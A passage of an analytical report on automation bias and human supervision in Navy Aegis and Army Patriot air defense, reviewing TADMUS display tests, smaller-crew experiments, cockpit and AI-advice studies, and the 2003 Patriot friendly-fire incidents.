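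The basis for assessment display addresses fixed beliefs more directly. An officer who is sure that an aircraft is hostile has little reason to search for contrary facts, but this display lists them beside the supporting ones. For Flight 655, it might have listed the aircraft's course toward the ship and its silence as evidence of a threat, and it would have listed the steady climb as evidence against one. The list of assumptions might have been even more useful. To call the aircraft an F-14, the team had to assume that the military IFF code came from it, and an officer who saw this written down could have ordered another check.

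Such a list also makes disagreement easier. On *Vincennes*, an officer had to jump up and call out that the aircraft might be commercial. A display can show the captain that possibility without a subordinate having to contradict anyone.

But the captain still has to look at the list, and the senior air-defense officer on *Vincennes* ignored an altitude readout on his own console. The list will also be wrong if its data are wrong. If friendly replies got stuck in *Gettysburg*'s computers, as Captain Eyer believes, a display that drew on those computers would have listed the replies as missing.

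### The test with eight teams

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the system with eight expert teams in the DEFTT simulator, concentrating on the captains and tactical action officers. This version had no map of its own but included a display comparing each track with known threats, which the officers disliked and the designers later dropped. Each team completed two scenarios with the system and two with only its usual displays, in an order that varied between teams. The peacekeeping scenarios involved many ambiguous contacts and little time.

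Observers checked once a minute and found the officers attending to the new system in 66 percent of the checks. Five independent experts had decided which contacts were critical. Teams with the system identified significantly more of these early and midway through a scenario, but not near the end, when the threats may have become obvious anyway. These teams were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against an imminent threat.

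The system made no difference to how often teams warned aircraft or pointed fire-control radars at them. Some of the experts argued that a well-informed commander might avoid such provocative steps. That is plausible, but it means either result could have counted in the system's favor.

The teams talked less when they had the system, mainly because they exchanged less sensor data. They also asked fewer questions about speed, altitude and radar signals. This frees time for judgment, but an officer who reads an altitude from a screen no longer hears any doubt in the operator's voice. With the system, teams tended to ask more often which track an unclear order referred to, though this difference could be due to chance.

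Morrison and colleagues could not measure the effect of each part of the display separately. The officers thought the basis for assessment would help them avoid attacking friendly and neutral aircraft, but they spent more time looking at other parts. The experiment therefore supports the system as a whole, but the case for showing counter-evidence is based on opinion and theory. The sample was small, and the published statistics appear to count each team twice.

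The last TADMUS experiment could have helped fill this gap. Johnston and colleagues planned to track the tactical action officer's eyes, which would have shown which parts of the display the officer used at critical moments. Work on such displays continued after TADMUS. In *Air Threat Assessment*, Liebhaber and Feher proposed guidelines for a similar aid, based on studies of how Navy officers judge threats.

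### Five people instead of nine

By the late 1990s, the Navy planned to save money on crews by running its next destroyer, the DD 21, with 95 people instead of 350. In *Key user support technologies to optimize future command crew efficiency*, Osga and Van Orden (2000) explained that people in the command center would have to supervise partly automated tasks instead of controlling weapons and sensors directly.

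A Navy laboratory in San Diego designed the Multimodal Watchstation, a console for this kind of work. On the enhanced version, a task manager showed an icon when the operator had a task to do, such as reporting a new aircraft. When the operator selected the icon, the console displayed the relevant information and a draft order or report for the operator to review and send. A basic version had fewer of these aids, so operators did more of the searching themselves.

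Osga (2003), in *Human-Centered Shipboard Systems and Operations*, compared eight nine-person Aegis crews using their normal equipment with eight five-person teams using the new consoles. Six of the smaller teams had the basic version and two had the enhanced one. In all 16 teams, one person directed fighters. The teams worked through the same two-hour scenario, in which they had to identify and warn aircraft, arrange fighter escorts and defend the ship.

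The smaller teams missed fewer reports of new aircraft, and the two with the enhanced consoles missed only one between them. The teams differed most clearly on track 132, an aircraft that behaved more and more suspiciously for several minutes and then attacked.

| Response to track 132 | Aegis crews | Basic consoles | Enhanced consoles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the changes in its movement | 1 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
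| Questioned or warned it | 2 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Engaged the missile it fired | 7 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

Most of the Aegis crews could still defend themselves, but only at the last second. A gap in warnings this wide would occur less than 1 percent of the time if the consoles and team size made no difference. However, Osga gives these detailed results for only one of the scenario's 25 critical events.

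The experiment also changed team size and consoles together, comparing nine-person teams on the old consoles with five-person teams on the new ones. The results therefore cannot show whether having fewer people helped, hurt or made no difference. A larger team with the new consoles might have done even better.

### The workload of a smaller team

Brockett, Scott-Nash and Pharmer, in *Verifying and Validating the Aegis Air Defense Warfare Human Performance Model*, used data from the same research program to check a computer model of an Aegis team. In the experiment, the smaller teams took 30 percent less time on average to begin reporting a new track. Average workload per person also fell, by an amount that depended on who rated it.

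| Source of rating | Whole scenario | Quieter first hour | Busier second hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team members | −12% | −17.3% | −7.3% |
| Team leaders | −2% | −9.7% | +4.2% |
| Expert observers | −32% | −36.1% | −27.8% |

The observers knew which equipment each team was using and rated the two groups about a year apart, so their large figure deserves the least weight. All three ratings rose more steeply between the first and second hours for the smaller teams. Among team members, the increase was 23 percent with the new consoles and 11 percent with the old ones. A small team may therefore have an easy watch most of the time but less spare capacity in heavy traffic.

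### When the automation is wrong

Neither Osga nor Brockett and colleagues report a test in which the automation failed or misidentified an aircraft. This is the most important gap in the evidence for smaller teams. If the aids failed and five people had to do the work of nine by the old methods, each would have 80 percent more to do.

A wrong identity could be harder to deal with than a breakdown, because the team would have no sign that it needed to change how it worked. The new consoles identified tracks automatically. Operators still had to verify each identity mentally, but Brockett and colleagues considered the time this took "negligible" and left identification out of their comparison of the model with the new teams. The check might be quick because the console presents the evidence well, or because people accept the label without examining it. The experiment did not distinguish between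 these explanations.

The computer model cannot answer the question either. It represented an expert team that made no errors from inexperience or fatigue, and it included little tactical decision-making. It can estimate how long a team will take to report an aircraft, but not whether anyone will notice that the machine has misidentified an airliner as a fighter.

### AI projects in 2026

Of the Navy's newer AI projects, the one closest to everyday use on Aegis ships identifies other vessels. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) reports that the Navy has awarded Applied Intuition a production contract to equip five Aegis destroyers with it. The system uses cameras and infrared sensors to detect and classify vessels, predict their movements and warn of dangerous courses, and it sends this information to both the bridge and the CIC.

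Such a system might have helped *Fitzgerald*, where the radar was badly tuned and the teams in the two rooms did not talk to each other, because a camera provides evidence that does not depend on the radar. But a production contract does not mean that crews are using the system yet, and Naval Today gives no figures for its accuracy.

Peck (2026) reports in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* that the Navy tested an AI sonar for finding submarines in a demonstration during the multinational Rim of the Pacific exercise. A demonstration shows that a tool can work at sea under certain conditions, but not how a crew will use it over a long deployment.

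In September 2026, the Pentagon was still looking for suppliers of missile defense software. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a request from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. The unit wanted software that could combine radar, video, satellite images and intelligence reports into a constantly updated account of threats, because existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart. Proposals were due on September 24, and the request itself is not evidence that anyone can build such software.

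The Navy has also planned aids that would recommend how a group of ships should fight. *How the US Navy is creating the 'nirvana of one combat system'* (Eckstein, 2023) describes the Integrated Combat System, which was then still a concept. The ships' computers would jointly compute a course of action from factors such as each ship's position and remaining missiles, and people would use decision aids to act on it quickly. This could prevent two ships from wasting missiles on the same target, but it could also spread one ship's mistaken identification to the whole group.

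None of these projects has given an Aegis CIC an AI adviser for aircraft identification or engagement, although the Navy may have other, secret projects. The automation known to be in service for those tasks still relies on doctrine statements.

In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, a July 2026 essay, Babick proposes practical questions about such tools, including whether they will work when the satellite link drops and whether sailors will trust them enough to use them but still think for themselves. The Navy has not answered either question in its published tests of smaller teams.

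### One person with an aid, or two people

Replacing two operators with one operator and an aid removes a person who might notice a mistake. On *Vincennes*, the tactical information coordinator made a second IFF check that contradicted the identification supervisor's reading. One person doing both jobs might not have made the second check, especially if a console had already supplied the identity.

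The same case supports the opposite argument, because the second check did not change the team's mind. A team can lose information each time one person passes it to another. About a fifth of the errors that Hutchins and Kowalski counted in the early TADMUS trials were failures to act on information the team already had. A single operator with all the evidence on one screen would avoid some of these failures and would have fewer track numbers to pass on and mix up.

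A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a decision-maker and a colleague each miss an error with probability m, and a warning from the colleague fails to get through with probability h. The chance that the error survives is

P = m[m + (1 − m)h]

If m is 10 percent and h is 20 percent, P is 2.8 percent. Replacing the colleague with an aid that misses 20 percent of errors lowers P to 2 percent, provided the remaining person still misses only 10 percent of the errors that the aid lets through. Two people who communicated perfectly would miss only 1 percent.

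This advantage disappears if the aid makes the person even slightly less watchful. In this example, the two-person team becomes safer again once the person's own miss rate rises from 10 percent to above 14 percent. If the person misses half of the errors the aid lets through, 10 percent of errors survive. The numbers are invented, but they show why a test with a correctly working aid is not enough to justify removing a person.

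An aid that reads the same track database as the operator also adds little as a cross-check, because it may repeat the database's mistakes.

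## Experiments on automation bias

The published tests of smaller air-defense teams did not show what happens when the automation is wrong. Psychologists have studied that question since the 1990s, mostly by giving people a simplified cockpit and an automatic aid that is sometimes wrong. The aid tends to improve performance when it works and worsen it when it fails.

### Levels of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of how much of a decision a computer makes. Cummings and Guerlain use a later version in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*.

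| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to object, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and chooses whether to tell the person |
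| 10 | Decides and acts alone |

By CSET's description, Auto SM is at about level 4 or 5, because the system picks a target and a person orders the engagement. Auto-Special is harder to place. Level 6 guarantees the person some time before the machine acts, but public sources describe no built-in delay in Auto-Special, so it may be closer to level 7.

A single level of automation cannot describe a whole system, so in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On an Aegis ship, for example, the person who approves a shot may be relying on an automatic label that nobody has checked.

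### Approving an action and stopping one

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of people who review AI output, distinguishes between being "in the loop" and "on the loop." A person in the loop must contribute before anything happens, while a person on the loop stands outside the process but can change or stop what it produces. The study treats this as a difference in kind, with a veto being more than a weaker form of approval.

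According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people who must approve many actions start to rubber-stamp them, and people who only monitor a process become less vigilant over time.

The two forms of automation bias are errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not announce it. If Aegis mislabels an aircraft, a mistaken launch under Auto SM requires an error of commission, while under Auto-Special an error of omission is enough.

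The main experiments gave people alerts or advice but not a limited time to veto an automatic action, so they provide more direct evidence about Auto SM than about Auto-Special.

### Separating automation bias from similar errors

Other habits of mind can lead to the same wrong decision, so researchers need experiments that separate them.

| Explanation | What the person does | How to test for it |
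|---|---|---|
| Automation bias (commission) | Follows a machine's wrong advice | Give some people the advice and others only the instruments that contradict it |
| Automation bias (omission) | Misses what the machine fails to announce | Present the same unannounced events with and without the aid |
| Complacency | Checks the machine too rarely | Record how often people look at other instruments, even when the machine is right |
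| Confirmation bias | Favors evidence that fits an earlier belief | Have the machine contradict the belief, and see which one the person follows |
| Trust in colleagues | Accepts another person's report | Give identical wrong advice, described as coming from a person or from a machine |

Complacency and automation bias overlap. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on both and explains them largely by where people direct their attention. Someone can be complacent for months without making a mistake, as long as the machine is right.

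Interviews afterward are a poor way to tell these errors apart. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots of highly automated aircraft flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots described their decisions, they tended to "remember" evidence they would have expected to see but which had not been there. An investigator with only their testimony might have concluded that they had checked the instruments.

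### The cockpit experiments

Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, psychologists who worked with NASA, ran many of the early experiments. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA from the late 1990s, describes one with 80 students. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Each student faced 100 such events in just over an hour.

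Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The experimenters told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right. The table shows the average number of events students got wrong. Some figures come from subtracting the scores that Skitka gives.

| Events | Wrong with the aid | Wrong without the aid |
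|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 4.97 | 16.15 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| 6 for which the aid gave wrong instructions | 3.92 | About 0 |
| All 100 | 11.33 | 16.32 |

The students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for those without it. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided students 65 percent correct on these events, which would mean they missed 35 percent, but only 41 percent fits the totals.) The aided students also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions, although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen. General carelessness cannot explain the difference, because the students without the aid did the same task and missed almost none of the unannounced events.

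The aid still reduced the total number of mistakes by almost a third. It prevented about 11 ordinary mistakes and caused about six new ones, so it did more harm than good if each new mistake was more than 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary one. Shooting down an airliner because of a wrong label is far worse than being slow to report a harmless track.

The students estimated that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, but they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for errors of omission and 0.66 for errors of commission.

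### Whether a second person helps

In Skitka's next experiment, 48 students did a similar task alone and 96 did it in pairs. One member of each pair steered and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the screen but also had to solve multiplication problems, which represented a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Across the whole experiment, crews missed an average of 31 percent of the unannounced events and followed 54 percent of the wrong instructions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who published the study in 2000, found no significant difference between individuals and pairs in either kind of error.

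The result is strong evidence that two people do not check a machine independently. If each person missed 31 percent of the events and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment would very probably have detected an improvement that large, though it could easily have failed to detect a small one.

Skitka had expected that two people might do better than one, but also that they might do worse, because people often make less effort in a group. In one earlier study, groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. Skitka's pairs also looked at the same display, and one member had other work to do. NASA also found automation errors among two-person crews of trained pilots, but did not test pilots flying alone for comparison.

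The result applies best to CIC operators who read the same track database and less well to those who use different sensors. An experiment that gave each member of a pair separate evidence might find a larger benefit.

The same study compared three kinds of training. Students with ordinary instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those told they must verify every instruction followed 3.31, and those taught about automation bias followed 2.59, or 43 percent. Only the lesson on automation bias made a significant difference. Adding the word "Verify" to each message did not help. No kind of training reduced errors of omission, so training may help a sailor who approves engagements more than one who has to notice that an automatic engagement is wrong.

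### Not looking, or not believing

When a person follows a machine's wrong advice, the remedy depends on whether they ignored the other instruments or read them and trusted the machine more.

Skitka gave 70 students a written problem in which an aircraft's computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students made 18 choices, each time knowing how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average was 0.01. The average was −0.01 for 69 other students given a similar problem about a car.

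Skitka concluded that errors of commission happen mainly because people do not look at the other evidence. This supports displays such as the TADMUS basis for assessment, which listed contrary facts beside the machine's conclusion. But the students had no time pressure or other tasks, and they knew exactly how reliable each source was. The average also did not describe every student, since some consistently favored the computer and others the gauges.

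### Tests with military tasks

With Navy funding, Cummings and Guerlain studied a computer aid for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Sixty-four engineering students chose a missile from a printed table to send to a new target, once with the computer's recommendations and once without. For half of the students, the computer's first choice was wrong because of a piece of intelligence it could not take into account.

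Students decided significantly faster with the recommendations, but not significantly more accurately overall. They made more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). Some of those mistakes may have come from the extra intelligence, which made the problem harder. To separate the two effects, the experiment would have needed students who had the intelligence but no recommendation.

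Cummings and Guerlain responded with a cautious design for their next prototype. The computer would find every missile able to reach the target (level 7 automation), but a person would choose among them without a recommendation (level 1). This leaves judgments that depend on outside information to a person.

A larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to air defense. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was correct.

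People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. Among those advised by an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those who knew a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpreted this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

The curve measures how readily people take advice, which is different from how often they take bad advice. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an adviser who claimed to know more.

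*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. It compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time and the survey respondents 9.0 percent, but these rates appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

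Kahn and colleagues think military education and familiarity with AI may explain the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, with practice scores of 77 percent against the public's 52 percent, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar to everyone. The difference remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but cadets differ from the public in other ways too.

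The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1 percent) as for an AI (6.5 percent). In the larger survey, people were most likely to follow a well-tested human, though they preferred an AI to a human when neither had finished training. Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to accept advice. If so, a CIC team should ask what evidence supports a colleague's confident report, just as it should for a label on a screen.

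### Ignoring a correct machine

People can also trust a machine too little. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley called this "disuse" and overreliance "misuse." Kahn and colleagues found that both the cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice (44.4 and 45.1 percent, respectively) far more often than they followed wrong advice.

Those figures may greatly exaggerate the problem. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their total for the cadets, 516, nearly equals the number of easier rounds with any AI advice. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and 44 percent of rounds had AI advice, which makes about 519. If the count includes rounds in which the AI agreed, a cadet who kept a correct first answer in those rounds would count as having rejected the AI.

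False alarms are a better reason to worry about disuse. Parasuraman and Riley blamed disuse largely on them, and they are hard to avoid when real threats are rare. Suppose an alerting system detects 99 percent of missiles and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless tracks, and one track in 10,000 is a missile. Only about one alert in 100 will be real, and operators who see 99 false alerts for each real one will learn to ignore the alerts.

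*Fitzgerald*'s crew, for example, had turned off their radar's automatic tracking. Kahn and colleagues also cite *Vincennes*, but wrongly say that Aegis had identified the aircraft as an airliner.

A crew trained only to doubt its machines, in order to reduce automation bias, may hesitate over a correct missile warning with seconds left to respond. Training should therefore include cases in which the machine is right and the operator's first impression is wrong.

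### What makes the errors more or less likely

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, people planning missile strikes used the automation more often when time was short, but their overall strategies did not change significantly. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone is uncertain.

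Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do in a CIC. An aid does not necessarily free up attention. The students in Skitka's first experiment found the task just as difficult with an aid as without one, and they did not steer significantly better with it.

**Accountability.** Mosier and colleagues tried making some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. It is unclear whether the feeling caused the checking, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Even so, the experiment gives little reason to expect much from a captain's reminder that everyone is responsible.

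Expertise does not prevent automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

**Information about uncertainty.** The cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the experimenters described an adviser as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. This suggests that people can adjust their trust when told how reliable a source is. But a sentence in a survey is much easier to absorb than a confidence figure beside each of 100 tracks.

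Another approach is to show the evidence without recommending an action. Cummings and Guerlain describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with icing. Pilots with a decision aid did better than those without one when its advice was right, but worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder advised designers to display only the aircraft's condition unless the aid was perfectly reliable.

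### Why rare failures are the hardest to catch

People are more likely to miss a machine's mistakes when the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Varying accuracy regularly reminds people to check.

Finding each error also takes more checking as failures become rarer. If identification rules mislabel one track in 1,000 and a proper check takes 15 seconds, an operator will spend more than four hours checking for every error found. Skipping most checks feels sensible, and on nearly every watch it has no consequences.

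Operators cannot easily learn a system's true failure rate from their own experience. A system that mislabels one track in 100 has a 13 percent chance of labeling 200 in a row correctly. Past performance also gives operators no warning of a new fault, such as the IFF problem that *Gettysburg*'s relieving watch did not know about.

Even an operator who looks may not notice a failure. The operator needs some way to tell a bad action from one that is merely unusual, and combat produces many unusual tracks.

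One remedy is to hand the task back to people from time to time. Earlier experiments found that this helps, and *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer model that reproduces the benefit. A CIC crew could identify some tracks by hand during quiet periods, or practice with planted errors in a simulator. Planting false identities in a live system during combat would be too dangerous.

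### How far the results apply to a CIC

Most of these studies tested students or members of the public who had nothing to lose. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that participants' expertise and incentives affect the results. Of the studies it collected, nine found automation bias and four did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while several of the nine used paid online workers who had little reason to review the AI's advice carefully. The studies that did find the bias in experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of it.

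Counting studies this way is rough, because a small study can miss a real effect. Even so, the 65 percent rate at which Skitka's students followed wrong instructions is unlikely to be a good estimate for trained Aegis operators. The pilots and dermatologists also made errors, so the rate for experts is not zero.

Other differences could make a CIC more vulnerable to automation bias. The machines in these experiments failed often, 12 times in 100 events in Skitka's first study, and the students knew they could fail. A sailor may stand watch for months without seeing a serious failure. The laboratory sessions also lasted about an hour, too short to reproduce the fatigue and routine of a long deployment.

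The experiments also left out the chain of command. Neither student in Skitka's pairs outranked the other, and the people in the aircraft surveys worked alone. In a CIC, a petty officer who doubts a label may have to contradict the tactical action officer as well as the computer.

The Navy could test the combined effect in its CIC simulators. Experimenters would label a tracked airliner hostile and give only one operator evidence that the label was wrong. Some teams would have to approve the engagement, and others would have to stop an automatic one. Comparing the teams with individuals who had all the same evidence would show whether teams caught more errors and caught them in time.

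## Aegis crews compared with Patriot crews

Experiments with students and cadets leave out the organizations in which military crews train and work. The U.S. Navy's Aegis ships and the U.S. Army's Patriot batteries allow a rough comparison, because they have similar automation but different crews, training and rules. If the Navy's division of labor makes people better supervisors, Aegis crews should catch errors that Patriot crews miss.

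### How a ship prepares its automatic rules

Paul Scharre, who had worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, visited the Aegis training center in Dahlgren. In *Army of None* (2018), he reports the center's commander, Captain Pete Galluch, describing how doctrine statements are prepared.

1. Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the planned missions, the region and the likely threats.
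2. The board recommends doctrine statements, and the captain approves them.
3. The crew groups the statements into packages. One kind is for situations with enough time to evaluate each contact. The other is for attacks that would overwhelm the operators, and a single button can activate it.
4. When the ship arrives, the crew turns the statements on with the weapons disabled, to see whether anything in the area would make the ship fire.
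5. The weapons rules then stay off until the captain expects a fight.

The fourth step relies on the Fire Inhibit Switch, the key switch in the CIC. Unless someone inserts the key and turns it from red to green, no electrical signal can launch a missile. The test is a sensible precaution, but the crew can discover a dangerous rule this way only if an aircraft that the rule would wrongly target flies past while they are watching.

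Only the captain, or a tactical action officer with the captain's written delegation, may activate weapons doctrine. Galluch recalled spending months at a time in the Persian Gulf with no weapons doctrine active. That was before the Red Sea fighting, and public sources do not show how often captains have activated it since.

### A demonstration at Dahlgren

Galluch's sailors ran several simulated engagements for Scharre. Firing manually took less than a minute. With "Semi-Auto" doctrine, a setting that CSET's comparison leaves out, the computers worked out part of the firing solution and cut the time by more than half. Under Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds of the tactical action officer turning the key to green, and the officer then turned it back to red. In the last run, the sailors pressed a button that destroyed the simulated missile in flight.

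The demonstration showed that the sailors could control the firing sequence, but not that they would recognize a friendly aircraft, because they expected each target and knew it was an enemy. This is narrower than Scharre's conclusion that the crew did not trust the automation at all. With Auto-Special active and a target on the screen, turning the key was the decision to fire. Such a safeguard works only if the person using it understands that they are deciding to fire, which an Army officer did not understand in 2003.

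### Patriot's crew and its automatic mode

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and an engagement control station, which is a van where two or three soldiers run the air battle. Their screen shows the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and an Air Force authority above it controls their engagements.

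John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where radar detects many more ambiguous objects. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. It reversed this policy after using the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and by 2002 its guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to CSET.

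Hawley criticizes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. An Aegis captain has much finer control over what the system may shoot at. Patriot crews could, however, set automatic fire for ballistic missiles and manual fire for other threats.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado jet on March 23, 2003, and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 on April 2. The two accidents had different causes.

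The Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait. Patriot's computers classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's older equipment could not connect to the battalion's network, and no one had loaded the codes it needed to read friendly IFF replies. The Tornado was not sending any replies. Other soldiers had gone to guard the battery after an attack at a nearby base, leaving a 22-year-old lieutenant just out of training and two enlisted soldiers in the van.

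The lieutenant asked other units by radio whether they saw the missile. None did, but their radars might not have been in a position to see it. Hawley (2007) writes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. They fired, but the target was an aircraft, and both men aboard were killed. Blind trust does not fully explain the decision, since the lieutenant had sought a second opinion but could reach nobody with conclusive evidence.

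Afterward the Army told crews to use manual mode against anti-radiation missiles and to keep their launchers on standby. On April 2, Patriot radars apparently interfered with one another and produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director meant only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so a launcher fired as soon as it became ready.

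The two interceptors found no ballistic missile and homed in on the nearby F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. His IFF was working, and Patriot's radar had correctly shown his jet as an aircraft. As on *Saratoga* in 1992, an officer gave what seemed to be a preparatory order without understanding what it would set off.

### Why supervision takes more expertise

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success, since crews had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It blamed the friendly-fire incidents on three broad shortfalls:

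- The IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.
- Patriot, Aegis and other air-defense systems did not share a reliable picture of the sky.
- Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software.

Only the third was specific to Patriot. The board thought automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the crews faced nine enemy missiles and 41,000 coalition flights. The board recommended giving operators more control.

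In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory how soldiers could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team studied the inquiries, interviewed people and watched crews train. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the Army had not fully corrected the problem or taught operators about it. Training was largely "rote drills", and inexperienced soldiers often held key positions.

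Hawley argues that automation requires the Army to use more experienced people, not less experienced ones. A supervisor has to understand the air battle and also how the software produces its results, where it tends to fail, and how to take over. Because the machine does most of the work, that person gets little practice. After 1991 the Army nevertheless reduced training and crew experience. Hawley warns that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if someone has to press a button.

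Hawley's case study did not compare crews with different amounts of training. He had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he may have been inclined to find what he had predicted. But a prediction made 11 years in advance is better evidence than an explanation devised afterward, and the Army's own board of inquiry also criticized the training.

### The Army tries a combat information center

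In a later test, the Army added a Fire Coordination Center, similar in concept to an Aegis CIC, to a Patriot battalion's command post. According to Hawley, the change reflected a belief that "two people inside a van" could no longer handle engagements. The new center would have to give the crew a better picture without delaying decisions too long.

The trial, in about 2006, settled neither point. The soldiers completed the scheduled training without reaching the required standard, and during the test they again shot at simulated friendly aircraft or nearly did. The result suggests that a larger team is not enough without expertise, but it does not show how a well-trained larger team would have performed.

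By 2017 the Army was teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications and had added oversight of engagement decisions. But Hawley reported that training was not much longer, that soldiers changed jobs before becoming proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

### The Georgetown comparison

CSET describes the Army's approach as a "bias towards the system" and the Navy's as a "bias towards the human." The table combines CSET's comparison with details from Scharre and Hawley.

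| | Aegis | Patriot in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for automatic fire | The ship's crew writes them and the captain approves them | Designers wrote them years earlier; crews choose a mode |
| Normal setting | Weapons rules off until a fight is likely | Automatic |
| People on watch | About 10 to 12 | Two or three in the van, with a battalion headquarters above |
| Seniority | A captain with perhaps 18 years' experience, or a qualified tactical action officer | Sometimes a new lieutenant |
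| Training | Warns that equipment may fail | Drills that encouraged trust in the system |
| Responsibility for firing | The captain | Divided among battery, battalion and Air Force authority |

The difference in seniority between Aegis and Patriot crews is smaller than it appears. On an Aegis ship, the tactical action officer may have to fire before the captain can intervene. In the Patriot case, the order that led to the F/A-18's loss came from battalion headquarters rather than from a new lieutenant in the crew's van.

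CSET's evidence about Navy training is also thin, because the 1991 training manual shows what the Navy wanted sailors to do, not how they behaved. CSET wrongly says that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian. But it concludes that both approaches carry a risk of accidents and does not claim that the Navy's is safer.

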